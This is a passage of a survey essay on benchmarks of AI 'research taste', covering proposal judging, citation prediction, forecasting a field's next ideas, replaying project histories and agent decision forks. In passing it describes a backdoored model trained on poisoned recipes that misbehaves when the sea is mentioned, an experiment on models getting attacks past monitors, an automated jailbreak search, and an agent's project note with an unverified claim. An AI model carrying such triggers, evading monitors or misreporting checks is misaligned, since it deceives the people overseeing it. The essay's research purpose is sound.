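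If five of the agent's fifteen experiments were sound, an average model with the ordinary prompt would approve about twelve, seven of them unsound. With the strict prompt, it would approve about four, two of them unsound, and reject three of the five sound ones. Some models did better than average. With the strict prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 72% of the unsound proposals and approved 66% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4 had the best balance of any model under the ordinary prompt but rejected every proposal under the strict one.

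The answer key comes from conference reviewers who had seen the results and may have been more forgiving of plans that worked. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone. Among those 327, the models approved 65% of the proposals that the researchers labeled unsound, and the same share of those that the reviewers labeled unsound. The published scores imply that the two sets of labels agreed on about 260 of the 327, or 80%. That is far more agreement than in *TASTE* or *Ideation Arena*, probably because the question is narrower and the middling cases were removed. The researchers were also strict, rejecting about 50 of the 119 proposals that the reviewers had considered sound, so some of the approvals that their labels count as model errors may have been correct.

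Familiarity with the papers doesn't seem to explain the bias, which was about as strong on 2026 submissions too recent to be in the models' training data. Giving an evaluator access to the literature didn't remove the bias either. Models do detect glaring faults. When Ho and colleagues replaced the experiments in 100 sound proposals with ones that didn't fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The model was less sensitive to subtler flaws, which are presumably the ones a researcher would most want help with.

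### What happened when researchers carried the ideas out

All these tests treat experts as the standard, so it matters whether experts can tell which proposals will work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* by having 43 researchers carry out ideas for new ways of prompting language models. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 24 of the ideas, and researchers had written the other 19.

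Each participant chose some preferred topics and then received an idea at random, without knowing where it came from. Participants had three months to carry out the idea and write a short paper on the results. They could change details such as datasets but not the central method. Another 58 researchers reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing the source of the ideas. Nearly every project received four or five reviews. Other experts had rated the same ideas as proposals in an earlier study, so Si and colleagues could compare the scores before and after execution.

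| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

As proposals, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. After the work was done, they scored lower on all four, though these differences aren't statistically significant when each project counts once. The AI ideas' scores clearly fell further than the human ideas' scores. On effectiveness, the AI ideas lost 1.9 points and the human ideas lost almost nothing.

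The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Reviewers of a proposal often assumed that the method would work and asked how interesting that would be. Reviewers of a finished project nearly always discussed the results, and they noticed weak comparisons, missing analyses and high costs that proposal reviewers had rarely mentioned. One AI idea had excited reviewers partly because the plan included ratings by native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human checks. Six of the AI ideas and none of the human ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, but excluding those six didn't change the conclusions.

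For choosing between experiments, the more important result is that experts' scores for individual proposals poorly predicted experts' scores for the finished work. For the AI ideas, the correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.09 for overall quality, 0.17 for effectiveness and −0.32 for excitement. For the human ideas, the correlations were 0.16, 0.02 and 0.21. This fits the near-random accuracy of the experts in Wen and colleagues' forecasting test.

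With only 24 and 19 ideas, though, a true correlation of 0.4 could easily show up as zero. Noise in the ratings also lowers the measured correlation. If half the variation in each set of scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3. The noise is considerable. The earlier study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), split its reviewers into two halves and checked whether they sorted the best and worst ideas the same way. The halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with 66% and 72% for reviewers of full papers at two large conferences. Seeing results seems to make experts agree more, but the scores they give after the work is done are still opinions about a paper, not direct measurements.

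The study doesn't refute *TASTE*, whose labels come from confident researchers who had discussed their views and were judging safety research, not prompting research. Such judgments may predict results better, but Baig and colleagues didn't have the proposals carried out, so we can't tell from their data. One reason to worry is that every proposal in *TASTE* came from a language model, and Si and colleagues found that experts overrated such proposals.

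Testing research ideas takes much less human labor than it did when Si and colleagues paid people for more than 4,000 hours of work. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a test in which three models each proposed fifty ideas and then wrote the code to try them. Many ran successfully, and the best from each model beat the starting program. When a task has a score and each trial is short, there is now little reason to ask experts to predict which idea will score best.

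### Questions with no measurable result

Much safety research isn't like that. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that safety researchers most want to know whether a powerful model would do serious harm if it had the chance, but nobody can safely give it that chance. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how well the results apply to the real case. Baig and colleagues conclude that human judgment has to serve as the answer key for the hardest questions, and that the best one can do is find the cases on which careful people agree.

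This is a good reason to build tests like *TASTE*, but it applies to some proposals more than others. Many of the 135 proposals describe experiments with definite outcomes. One would measure how much more often a model gets an attack past its monitors when it can read records of its own earlier sessions. Someone could run that experiment and learn whether the researchers had expected the right result. Running all 50 proposals in the benchmark could take up to 400 months of researchers' time on the fellowship's terms, but a random sample of five or ten would already be informative. The results still wouldn't settle whether the questions had been worth asking, because the only answer key for that is what experts think.

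Bowkis and colleagues also give a reason to distrust that key. They define a class of tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, and they include steering a body of research in it. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and discussion among them would only have produced more agreement. Experiments eventually corrected the error, but in safety research the correction might come only after a company had released a dangerous model.

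Training makes this worse. If a company trains a model to propose what experts approve of, its remaining mistakes will mostly be ones that experts don't notice. The model's agreement with the experts would then keep rising while the quality of its proposals stayed the same or fell. Discussion and filtering for confidence can remove careless errors and random disagreement from the key, but they can't reveal an error that all ten researchers share. Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways forward: training models on tasks that people can check and hoping the skill carries over, or breaking hard judgments into parts that people can assess. They consider both unsolved for this kind of work.

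## Can the later scientific record serve as the answer key?

A whole field's later work is harder to sway than the judgment of a panel of ten researchers. To use that work as an answer key, a test designer picks a date, gives a model only the literature up to that date, and asks it to judge ideas or propose new ones. The designer then compares the answers with what researchers published or cited afterwards. The model may still have seen some of that later work in training, because the cutoff only limits what it reads during the test.

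### Predicting which papers get cited

Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *TastyBench*, tested whether models can tell which projects will speed up a field. Their answer key was citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations. They counted each paper's citations over its first 15 months and fitted a straight line:

$$C(t) = a + bt$$

Here $C$ is the total number of citations after $t$ months and the slope $b$ is the citation velocity. A paper with 30 citations after three months and 90 after nine has a velocity of 10 citations per month.

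Mahajan and colleagues started with 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, each with at least 20 citations. They kept the 38 that proposed a better algorithm for maths, coding or reasoning. A language model reduced each abstract to its core idea and left out the results. The model under test then compared the ideas in pairs, and its choices produced an Elo ranking, as wins and losses do in chess. The model's score was the correlation between this ranking and the ranking by citation velocity.

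Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, even when they were told that only citations mattered. Longer summaries of the methods, which were available for 25 of the papers, didn't help much. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 when given the full introductions and methods sections, but these often discuss results. Mahajan and colleagues treat 0.525 as the minimum for a superhuman judge and conclude that the models don't have superhuman taste. They don't claim that the models are worse than people, because they had no human scores and suspect that citation velocity is a flawed measure. The sample was also only 38 papers. At that size, a judge with no skill would get a correlation of zero, give or take about 0.16, so the test could easily miss a modest ability.

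Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, got much better results by training models on citations. They built 720,341 pairs of preprints published through 2024. The two papers in each pair came from the same subfield and about the same time, and their citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. The model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them, and earned a reward if it picked the paper with more citations.

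The main tests used wider citation gaps. As in Wen and colleagues' forecasting test, a model had to be right in both orders, so independent coin tosses would score 25%. These are the results for Qwen3-30B, the stronger of two main models:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs similar to the training data | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| 904 pairs of papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
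| The 194 of these pairs from September to December 2025 | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Physics pairs, after training on computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| 160 pairs of biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| 611 pairs of conference submissions, by reviewers' scores | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| 599 pairs, by attention in news and social media | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The gains carried over to later years almost in full. The papers from September to December 2025 came out after Qwen3-30B's release, so the model can't have seen them in training. Transfer to other fields was weaker. Training on computer science alone raised accuracy in physics by 6.5 percentage points, compared with 16.8 when the training data included physics. The gain in biology amounts to nine pairs. The test on reviewers' scores was easy because it paired some of the best-rated submissions with some of the worst.

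GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without any of this training, so the training mostly brought a small model up to the level of a large one. These models did well where those in TastyBench did badly because the tasks differed. Tong and colleagues' models read abstracts, which usually report results, and the papers in each pair differed by at least 32 citations on the main test. For TastyBench, Mahajan and colleagues removed the results and used papers on one narrow topic, all of them reasonably successful. Their task is closer to that of an agent choosing among fifteen candidate experiments, because the agent has no abstracts to read.

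The trained model also seems to have learned what is popular. In one example, it correctly predicted that a paper on an optimisation algorithm would get more citations than one on generating training data, partly on the grounds that interest in algorithms would last longer. That forecast is sensible, but it would have been the same for a mediocre paper on the same algorithm. Training also improved the model's predictions of attention from news and social media, which again suggests that it learned what is popular.

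Tong and colleagues then used a small version of the citation judge to train another model to propose follow-up ideas. When three large language models were asked which idea would get more citations, they picked the trained model's over the untrained model's 81.5% of the time. Training with an ordinary model as the judge achieved 73%, so the citation data added only 8.5 points. Nobody carried out any of the ideas.

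In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), models rate 300 papers from 1996 to 2023, spread evenly over physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology, medicine and finance. The answer key is a weighted average of seven publication statistics, including citations (29.5%) and journal prestige (15.3%). The others cover a paper's references, its topics, how much it differs from or displaces earlier work, and the number of authors and countries. Gao and colleagues set the weights by how well each statistic predicts citations or journal prestige in 998 quantum physics papers.

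This key can reward things that have little to do with taste. A 1998 paper on cooling trapped atoms scores 46.4 out of 100 overall but only 13.8 for teamwork, which counts for 10.1% of the total. The same research would score 55.1 overall if it had enough co-authors from enough countries.

Four of the ten models improved the most when they could use tools that look up citation counts, journals, authors and references. Their accuracy scores rose from between 20 and 33 out of 100 to between 47 and 52, which is unsurprising because the tools supply much of the answer key. On the three statistics meant to capture novelty and disruption, the models' ratings barely correlated with the key, with or without tools. Gao and colleagues haven't yet added expert ratings of the papers, so it isn't clear whether the models are bad at recognising novelty or the statistics are bad at measuring it.

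### Forecasting a field's next ideas

Agents have to come up with experiments as well as judge them, and the later record can test both skills. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models the recent literature on 52 machine-learning topics at twelve monthly cutoffs (624 cases). For each case, a model proposed up to five ideas, and another model compared them with papers from roughly the next four months. An idea counted as a match if a paper had nearly the same problem and method and carried out at least part of the idea's core.

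Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model from 2024, had at least one match in 95% of cases when it first condensed the recent literature into a paragraph. GPT-4.1 had one in 76% of cases with the same method, and in 49% when it worked directly from recent abstracts. Allowing five ideas per case inflates these rates. Only 55% of Qwen2.5-14B's individual ideas and 30% of GPT-4.1's matched. If each idea had an independent 30% chance of matching, at least one of five would match 83% of the time.

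Qwen2.5-14B also made vaguer forecasts. A model that hadn't seen the later papers rated Qwen2.5-14B's ideas 6.5 for breadth on a scale from 0 to 12, against 3.6 for GPT-4.1's. Across the models in that comparison, the broadest ideas matched a later paper 41% of the time and the most specific ones 21%. Li and colleagues couldn't work out how much of Qwen2.5-14B's lead comes from vagueness. It still led under a stricter matching rule, but a vague idea can pass that rule too.

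It is hard to decide whether a paper matches a forecast. In an earlier version of the test, one forecast described an automated jailbreak search that plans its tactics over several turns. The judge accepted a paper whose system chooses among seven ready-made attacks, but rejected one whose system discovers its own strategies. In a separate check, eight people labelled pairs of ideas and papers, and they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (0.135 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

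### Covering a whole field's work

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) also compared proposals with later papers, but their main result was much less favorable. They collected literature published through the end of 2025 in four areas: machine-learning systems, code generation, world models (learned simulations of an environment) and automated research. Agents built on six language models searched this literature and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which Zhong and colleagues compared with 11,566 papers from January to August 2026. By the study's measure, the agents reached about 26% of the human level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas.

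To get the idea score, a language model summarises each paper and proposal in five parts: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model compares each human paper with the five most similar proposals and records which parts match. The paper's score is

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = -\log_2 p_i$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if any of the five proposals matches part $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that part. Rare matches therefore count for more. In machine-learning systems, 28% of papers share a problem with one of their closest neighbours and 4% share an approach. The weights are about 1.8 and 4.6, so matching the approach earns two and a half times as much as matching the problem.

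Human papers also score low on this measure. Compared with one another, the 2026 papers average between 10.5% and 13.9%, depending on the area, and this is the "human level". Zhong and colleagues' 18% is a score for how much of the content of all the later papers a set of proposals anticipated, with extra credit for specifics. It is not the share of the agents' ideas that were good, or even the share that matched. It also differs from Li and colleagues' 95%, which came from asking whether any of five ideas resembled some later paper.

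The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, since most sets contained 300 proposals and couldn't cover as much ground as the 1,136 to 5,188 human papers in an area. Zhong and colleagues therefore had two of the models write as many proposals as there were human papers. The scores rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level, so size explains only part of the gap. Human researchers could also draw on more recent work. Someone who published in August 2026 could build on research from that spring, which the agents never saw.

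### Why broad directions match better than approaches

Zhong and colleagues labelled every paper and proposal by task and method. DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents that had assigned topics and could read one another's proposals covered nearly all of the human researchers' tasks and methods, but only about half of the combinations of the two. Even that overlap produced few matching ideas. Topics can be inferred from the existing literature, but there are many ways to attack a problem, and human researchers seldom pick the same one.

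One of the 2026 papers, for example, deals with models that are made up of many sub-networks, called experts, and are too large to fit in fast memory. Experts have to be loaded as they are needed, which takes time. The researchers retrained the part of the model that chooses among experts so that it would reuse those already loaded. An agent had noticed the same problem but proposed to predict which experts would be needed and load them early, without changing the model. In a second example, the human researchers also changed the network, while the agent kept it fixed and built something around it. Two examples are too few to establish a pattern, but *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also found that models' ideas cluster around particular kinds of opportunity, while human papers are more varied.

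Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models have more trouble choosing an approach than finding a problem worth studying. Their figures only partly support this. With assigned topics, DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched the problem of 1.8% of the human papers in machine-learning systems, while other human papers matched 28%. It matched the approach of 0.1%, compared with 4% for other human papers. The model is already far behind when it has to turn a broad topic into a specific problem, and it is proportionally further behind when it has to choose an approach. Llama 4 Scout did much better, matching 10% on problems and 0.9% on approaches.

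Llama 4 Scout's success is also a reason to distrust the measure. It matched more human ideas than any other model, but its proposals got by far the lowest ratings when eleven researchers rated a sample of proposals without knowing their source. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the worst at matching, got the highest ratings of the six models. The ratings are rough, with 16 proposals per model, but they provide no evidence that a model whose ideas resemble later papers has better ideas.

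### Choosing what to work on

*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used the later record to test decisions instead of full proposals. Its 500 tasks cover four areas, including language-model agents and image generation. They include predicting which of several directions will gain momentum, identifying the bottleneck holding back a line of work, ranking a team's options, and choosing a suitable conference for a project. A language model drafted the tasks and answers from patterns in papers published before and after the cutoff, and experts checked and revised them.

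The answers' alignment with later developments ranged from 0.59 to 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each type of task has its own scoring rule, so these scores aren't percentages of correct answers. Agents that could search a library of earlier papers scored only about 0.02 higher on average than the same models answering from memory, but their answers were usually more persuasive according to a measure trained on people's ratings.

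In one case, an agent ranked several research options. Its evidence was sound enough to score 0.89 for traceability, but its ranking scored 0.20 for alignment. It put work on evaluating embodied AI (systems such as robots) last because the evaluation tools were immature. The answer key put the same work first because that same lack of good evaluation was the main obstacle. Tian and colleagues found that errors of this kind, such as confusing a symptom with a cause, were associated with much lower alignment but little change in how well an answer could be traced to its evidence. When they added a check for such errors before the final decision, alignment rose by 0.03.

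### What the record leaves out

The studies deal with different weaknesses of the method:

| Study | Popular topics and large fields | Models remembering the papers | Good ideas that nobody tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahajan and colleagues | One narrow topic and period | No control | No control |
| Tong and colleagues | Pairs matched by subfield and date; extra tests match researcher or topic | Test on papers newer than the models | No control |
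| Gao and colleagues | No control | No control | Not tested, as all the papers exist |
| Li and colleagues | Methods compared on the same topics and dates | Limits on what models read, not on their training | No control |
| Zhong and colleagues | Every paper counts equally, cited or not | Two of the six models predate the 2026 papers | Blind review of unmatched proposals |
| Tian and colleagues | Options drawn from a map of each area | Older models, and a search of answers for later names | Several acceptable answers for many tasks |

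Tong and colleagues' controls for popularity are the most thorough. In 541 pairs, both papers came from the same computer scientist, subfield and quarter of the year, so a famous author or university couldn't reveal the answer. In another 245 pairs, the papers covered similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points on both sets. But a fashionable question can attract more citations than a better one in the same subfield, and early counts miss papers whose importance takes years to show. Tong and colleagues counted citations of the 2025 papers in July 2026, when the newest were about seven months old.

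In forecasting tests, an idea about a crowded topic has more chances to match a later paper. The number of later papers in Li and colleagues' cases ranged from 35 to 1,722. Comparing models on the same cases is still fair, but a high score on a crowded topic is weak evidence of foresight.

Models' memory of later papers seems to be a smaller problem than expected. In Zhong and colleagues' study, the four models that may have seen the 2026 papers reached about 14% of the human level, while the two older models reached 26%. The models differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that exposure is harmless, but any exposure clearly didn't produce high scores. Li and colleagues can't rule out that their models had seen the later papers. This is unlikely to matter much for Qwen2.5, because it came out in September 2024, before nine of the twelve cutoffs. Tian and colleagues searched 5,000 answers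 for names that appeared only after the cutoff and found 117 possible cases, none of which was a leak. A model could still vaguely remember where a field went, which a search for names wouldn't catch.

Only Zhong and colleagues attempted to test directly whether ideas that nobody tried were overlooked opportunities. Reviewers rated these unmatched proposals about as highly overall as the matched ones (38 versus 39 out of 100) but thought them less likely to succeed (47 versus 54). Human papers averaged about 71 for likely success. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched ideas are weaker, not just different. That may be right on average, but the reviewers correctly guessed that a proposal came from an AI 86% of the time, so they weren't really blind. They were also predicting success, a kind of judgment that proved unreliable when Si and colleagues had ideas carried out. And an average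 can hide a few excellent proposals, which are the ones an agent would most want to find.

None of the six studies can correct for unpublished failures. If ten groups try an idea, all fail and none publishes, a model that proposes that idea gets the same score as one that proposes a good idea nobody has tried, and a model that avoids the failed idea gets no credit. Researchers can find such failures only by running the experiments, as Kanke did, or by consulting individual projects' records of their decisions.

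Counting a match as success is also a problem because if an idea matches a paper that came out within four months, somebody was probably already working on it, and the model's proposal would have added little. Such forecasts are useful for keeping up with a field or avoiding duplication. But an agent that chose its fifteen experiments to match what others were about to publish would do well on these tests while wasting most of its computing time. The record will also become less independent as researchers rely more on AI for their ideas. Zhong and colleagues note that models had already helped with some of the 2026 papers, though they argue that humans still decide whether to release a paper.

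## Can a model be tested by replaying real research projects?

A project's code, logs and notes preserve many of the failures that published papers leave out, and they allow a closer test of judgment than citations do. A test designer picks a decision from the project, shows the model only what the researchers knew then, and asks it what to do next. The designer can compare the answer with what the researchers did or with what later proved better. Researchers make bad choices too, so these two standards can differ, and a model that copies the researchers' next step will repeat some of their mistakes.

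### Decisions recovered from code

Research code usually comes with a history of saved changes, called commits. In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) used these histories to build ResearchTrails, a collection of 13,271 decisions from 599 projects. They started with about 15,000 papers from NeurIPS, a large AI conference. They kept a project only if its code had at least five commits before the paper came out, spread over 30 days or more. About 4% of the papers passed this and other filters.

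A language model read the code changes in order, ignored routine ones such as formatting, and grouped the rest into decisions. For example, a commit that rewrites part of a program, one that updates the training script and one that plots the results could become a single decision to test a new method. The model had to quote the code behind each decision, and the software discarded any quotation that didn't match the code exactly. The model also labelled 76% of the decisions as retained, 12% as replaced by a later choice and 12% as abandoned without a replacement.

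In the test, a model sees the first one to three decisions of an unfamiliar project and proposes the next. A judge model compares the proposal with the researchers' actual decision. It gives up to two points for acting on the same component, such as the evaluation data, and up to two for the same operation, such as replacing it. The judge ignores exact settings, so increasing the batch size (how many examples a program learns from at once) to 16 counts as the same decision as increasing it to 32.

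Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 1.33 out of 4 with no help and 1.62 with written advice that Claude Opus 5 had extracted from the histories of 19 other projects. Advice based only on final papers left the average at 1.33, and advice from the same histories with the decisions shuffled raised it only to 1.35. So the order in which researchers did things seems to contain useful information that papers leave out.

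Gong and colleagues also trained the small model Qwen3-8B to predict the next decision. It scored 1.20 after fine-tuning on the histories, and 1.51 after further training that rewarded similarity to the real decision. The reward used the same scoring rule as the test, so part of that gain may come from learning to produce answers the judge scores highly.

The scoring rule measures how closely a model's decisions match the researchers' decisions, not how good the model's decisions are. A model gets full credit for repeating a decision that the researchers later abandoned, and little credit for a better idea that they never had. The project histories also leave out any idea that the researchers rejected before writing code for it.

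### Completing safety papers

A study posted on LessWrong tested whether models can "autocomplete" AI safety research. The researchers showed seven models the main finding of each of four papers from 2026 and hid 36 follow-up experiments and analyses. Each model proposed up to 64 experiments per paper. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether any proposal was the same study as a hidden one, regardless of the result it predicted.

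The scores varied more between papers than between models. With 64 proposals each, the models together found all 8 hidden experiments in one paper, 10 of 12 in another, 7 of 9 in a third and only 2 of 7 in the last. That last paper describes a model trained on harmless recipes mixed with poisonous fish recipes, which behaves well in ordinary tests but badly when a prompt mentions the sea. Five of the seven hidden experiments dealt with inoculation prompting, which means asking for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it when not asked. No model proposed trying this. One model suggested giving the trained model to testers who don't know its training data, to see if they could find the trigger. This seems a good experiment, but it earned no credit.

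GPT-5.5 also found more of the hidden experiments when it made more proposals. In the easiest paper, it found an average of 2.2 of the 8 with four proposals and 6.0 with 32. But an agent that can run only one of its fifteen candidate experiments gains little from having a good one somewhere on the list.

The study's check for memorised papers was unreliable. The researchers showed each model the shortened paper and asked whether it recognised the paper or could recall the missing experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 claimed to know one of the papers, so the researchers excluded both models' results on that paper from the combined count. But a reader pointed out that Haiku 4.5 came out about two months before the paper did, so its claim was almost certainly wrong.

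One of the researchers then gave the models only the titles and asked for the authors' surnames. No model could name any of the disputed paper's authors. For the fish-recipe paper, three models named four of the five authors, but they could have guessed, because most of that team had already written a well-known paper on the same subject. The reader suggested asking for as many details of a paper as possible and comparing the answers with those of a model too old to have seen it. This seems a better check, because the older model's answers show how much can be guessed.

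### Forks in the runs of AI agents

Both studies treat the researchers' path as correct. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead looked for decisions where somebody had tried both options. Their test, Taste-Bench (separate from TASTE and TasteVal), has 502 questions drawn from records of AI agents at work rather than human projects. Of these, 390 are from software engineering and 112 from AI research.

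A parallel fork comes from two attempts at the same task that reach a similar point and then diverge, one succeeding and the other failing. In one task, agents had to repair a language model with a corrupted embedding table, which turns words into numbers. One attempt retrained only that table, while the other multiplied all the table's values by various constants. Retraining cut the model's error to 7.38 and rescaling left it at 10.15, so retraining is the right answer.

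A detour fork comes from a single run in which an agent tries one approach, fails, and recovers with another. For example, one agent was looking for the exact formula behind a table of numbers. It had found one term and tried to build the rest by adding and subtracting another variable directly, which failed. It then tried functions of that variable and found that the cosine gave an exact match. The model under test sees the record up to the step before the failed attempt and has to choose between the two approaches.

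GPT-5.6 Sol found the forks, and four other models filtered them. Pan and colleagues discarded a question if all four could answer it from the wording of the options alone. They also required all four to agree on the answer after reading the full record. Of 4,657 possible forks, 502 passed every check.

As in Wen and colleagues' forecasting test, an answer counts only if it is right in both orders, so independent guesses would score 25%. These are the average scores of 14 models:

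| | Software engineering | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel forks | 58.1% (124 questions) | 50.9% (48 questions) |
| Detour forks | 35.9% (266 questions) | 50.8% (64 questions) |

Pan and colleagues conclude that detours are harder in both fields, but in AI research the difference is a tenth of a point. The score on engineering detours may be low partly because each question comes from a fork where an agent had already chosen the wrong option, so the questions test mistakes that models tend to make.

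GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest overall score, 59.7%, with both fields weighted equally. It scored 65% when each order was counted separately, where guessing would score 50%.

Scores fell sharply when the deciding evidence came later. GPT-5.5 rated how much of the future someone would need to see before the right choice became clear. The models averaged 62% where a decisive fact was already visible, but 21% where they would have needed a completed test or more work to know. For the more consistent models, 21% is worse than random guessing, though Pan and colleagues describe it as near random. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22% on the questions that needed later evidence. It changed its answer between orders on only 54 of all 502 questions, and if those changes were spread evenly, it picked the wrong direction both times on about two thirds of the questions that needed later evidence. More reasoning didn't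 raise its overall score, which was 56% at both its lowest and highest settings.

Pan and colleagues improved a model's choices through training. They had the model explain each choice while knowing the answer, then trained a copy to reason similarly without seeing it. On engineering questions from unfamiliar tasks, the score rose from 30% to 48%. They then gave the trained model's choices as advice to another agent working on 41 of those tasks, and that agent's success rate rose from 15% to 34%. But the advice relied on decision points found in earlier runs of the same tasks, so the model only had to choose between two known options, one of which had worked before. On a new project, an agent would also have to notice that there was a decision to make and think of the better option.

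### When researchers overruled an agent

*Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses 248 decisions where a senior researcher corrected an agent's plan. The decisions come from six months of work on 26 projects in six fields, including robotics and applied mathematics. The model being tested reads the project record from before the correction and chooses between the agent's plan and the corrected one.

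In one project, a small language model scored zero on three groups of coding problems. The agent planned to try a larger model, but the researcher kept the small one and told the agent to find tasks that suited it. A later audit found that the scoring program had failed to extract the model's answers, so the zeros did not measure the model's ability.

The best result for any model at any reasoning setting was 63.5%, compared with 73.4% for researchers new to the projects. At medium effort, four of the five models preferred the agent's original plan more often than the corrected one. All five did worse with the project record than without it. The record may mislead them because it contains the agent's own mistakes. In the coding example, one project note contained an unverified claim that earlier checks had ruled out a scoring fault.

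These scores don't show how often models make bad research decisions in general. Sun and colleagues kept almost only cases where model answers had varied, removing decisions that models consistently got right or consistently got wrong. They didn't select cases by human answers in the same way, so the comparison with researchers isn't entirely fair. A language model also wrote each corrected plan after reading the project's whole history, so the plans may reflect some hindsight.

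### Giving an agent the whole question

A fork test supplies the options, but in the shadow evaluations in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents had to decide for themselves how to get from a question to a finished paper. The questions came from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers. One was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model built for tables differ from what it expects. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original submissions graded the results as they would conference submissions. They gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

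Both reviewers found the agents' initial hypotheses similar to their own early approaches, so the agents might have scored well at first on a measure of resemblance such as Gong and colleagues'. Kirgis and colleagues identify five ways the work then went wrong.

The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires, relying on small, artificial or hand-picked data and treating weak negative results as findings. Their own AI reviewer rejected every draft, often for reasons the human reviewers later gave. The agents responded without much creativity, mostly adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They rarely backtracked far enough. The agent working on the detector ruled out six approaches in 14 hours, then spent the rest of the time arguing that no such detector was possible.

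The agents also underused their resources. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, and both agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Finally, they lost track of instructions. Both papers exceeded the page limit, although the agents had acknowledged the rules early on.

The set-up may explain some of this. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had failed, which could have encouraged the negative results. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on a different approach themselves. However, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw mostly the same failures, although this agent, unlike the earlier ones, used up its $3,000 in about two days. Both models are now several months old, and newer agents may do better.

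### Better designs, but not better questions

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, evaluated the choice of question separately from the design of the study. For their test, SnyderBench, they gave summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist, to 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and asked the models to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model made 15 attempts. PhD candidates in American politics and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's published papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly, and which study would teach more if nobody yet knew the results.

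GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Almost all models released since January 2026 won more often than they lost. They had learned to look for natural experiments, in which an outside event or rule affects one group but not another, as a deliberate experiment would. But most models still did worse than Snyder on the value of their questions.

The graders compared the models' plans with completed studies, some of them decades old. Snyder had to use data he could get, whereas a proposal can assume that suitable data exist. Nobody has carried out the studies the models proposed, and Si and colleagues found that AI proposals lost their lead over human ones once researchers carried out both.

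The result on questions is also uncertain, because the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that the quality of a political science question may not be objective enough to serve as a target for a model. But if the votes were purely random, models would win about half the time, so their losses suggest either that the human graders shared a weak preference for Snyder's questions or that the AI graders account for much of the gap.

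### The branch nobody ran

Suppose the researchers in the opening example removed near-duplicate texts and gained half a point, while a model shown the same record would have changed the learning steps. The record contains no result for the model's choice, so marking it right or wrong would be arbitrary. Marking it wrong, for example, assumes that the researchers chose well. This problem is most serious for ResearchTrails and for completing safety papers, where a model loses points for any departure from the researchers' path.

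A replay test can accept any valid solution, not just the original one. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) does this with 75 tasks from researchers' real sessions with agents. In each task, the model gets the unfinished files and is told what piece of work to do next. A checklist covers what the work has to achieve, not how the original agent did it. The best model met every requirement on 66% of tasks. But the researcher has already chosen the next step, so the checklist can't show whether a different step would have been more useful.

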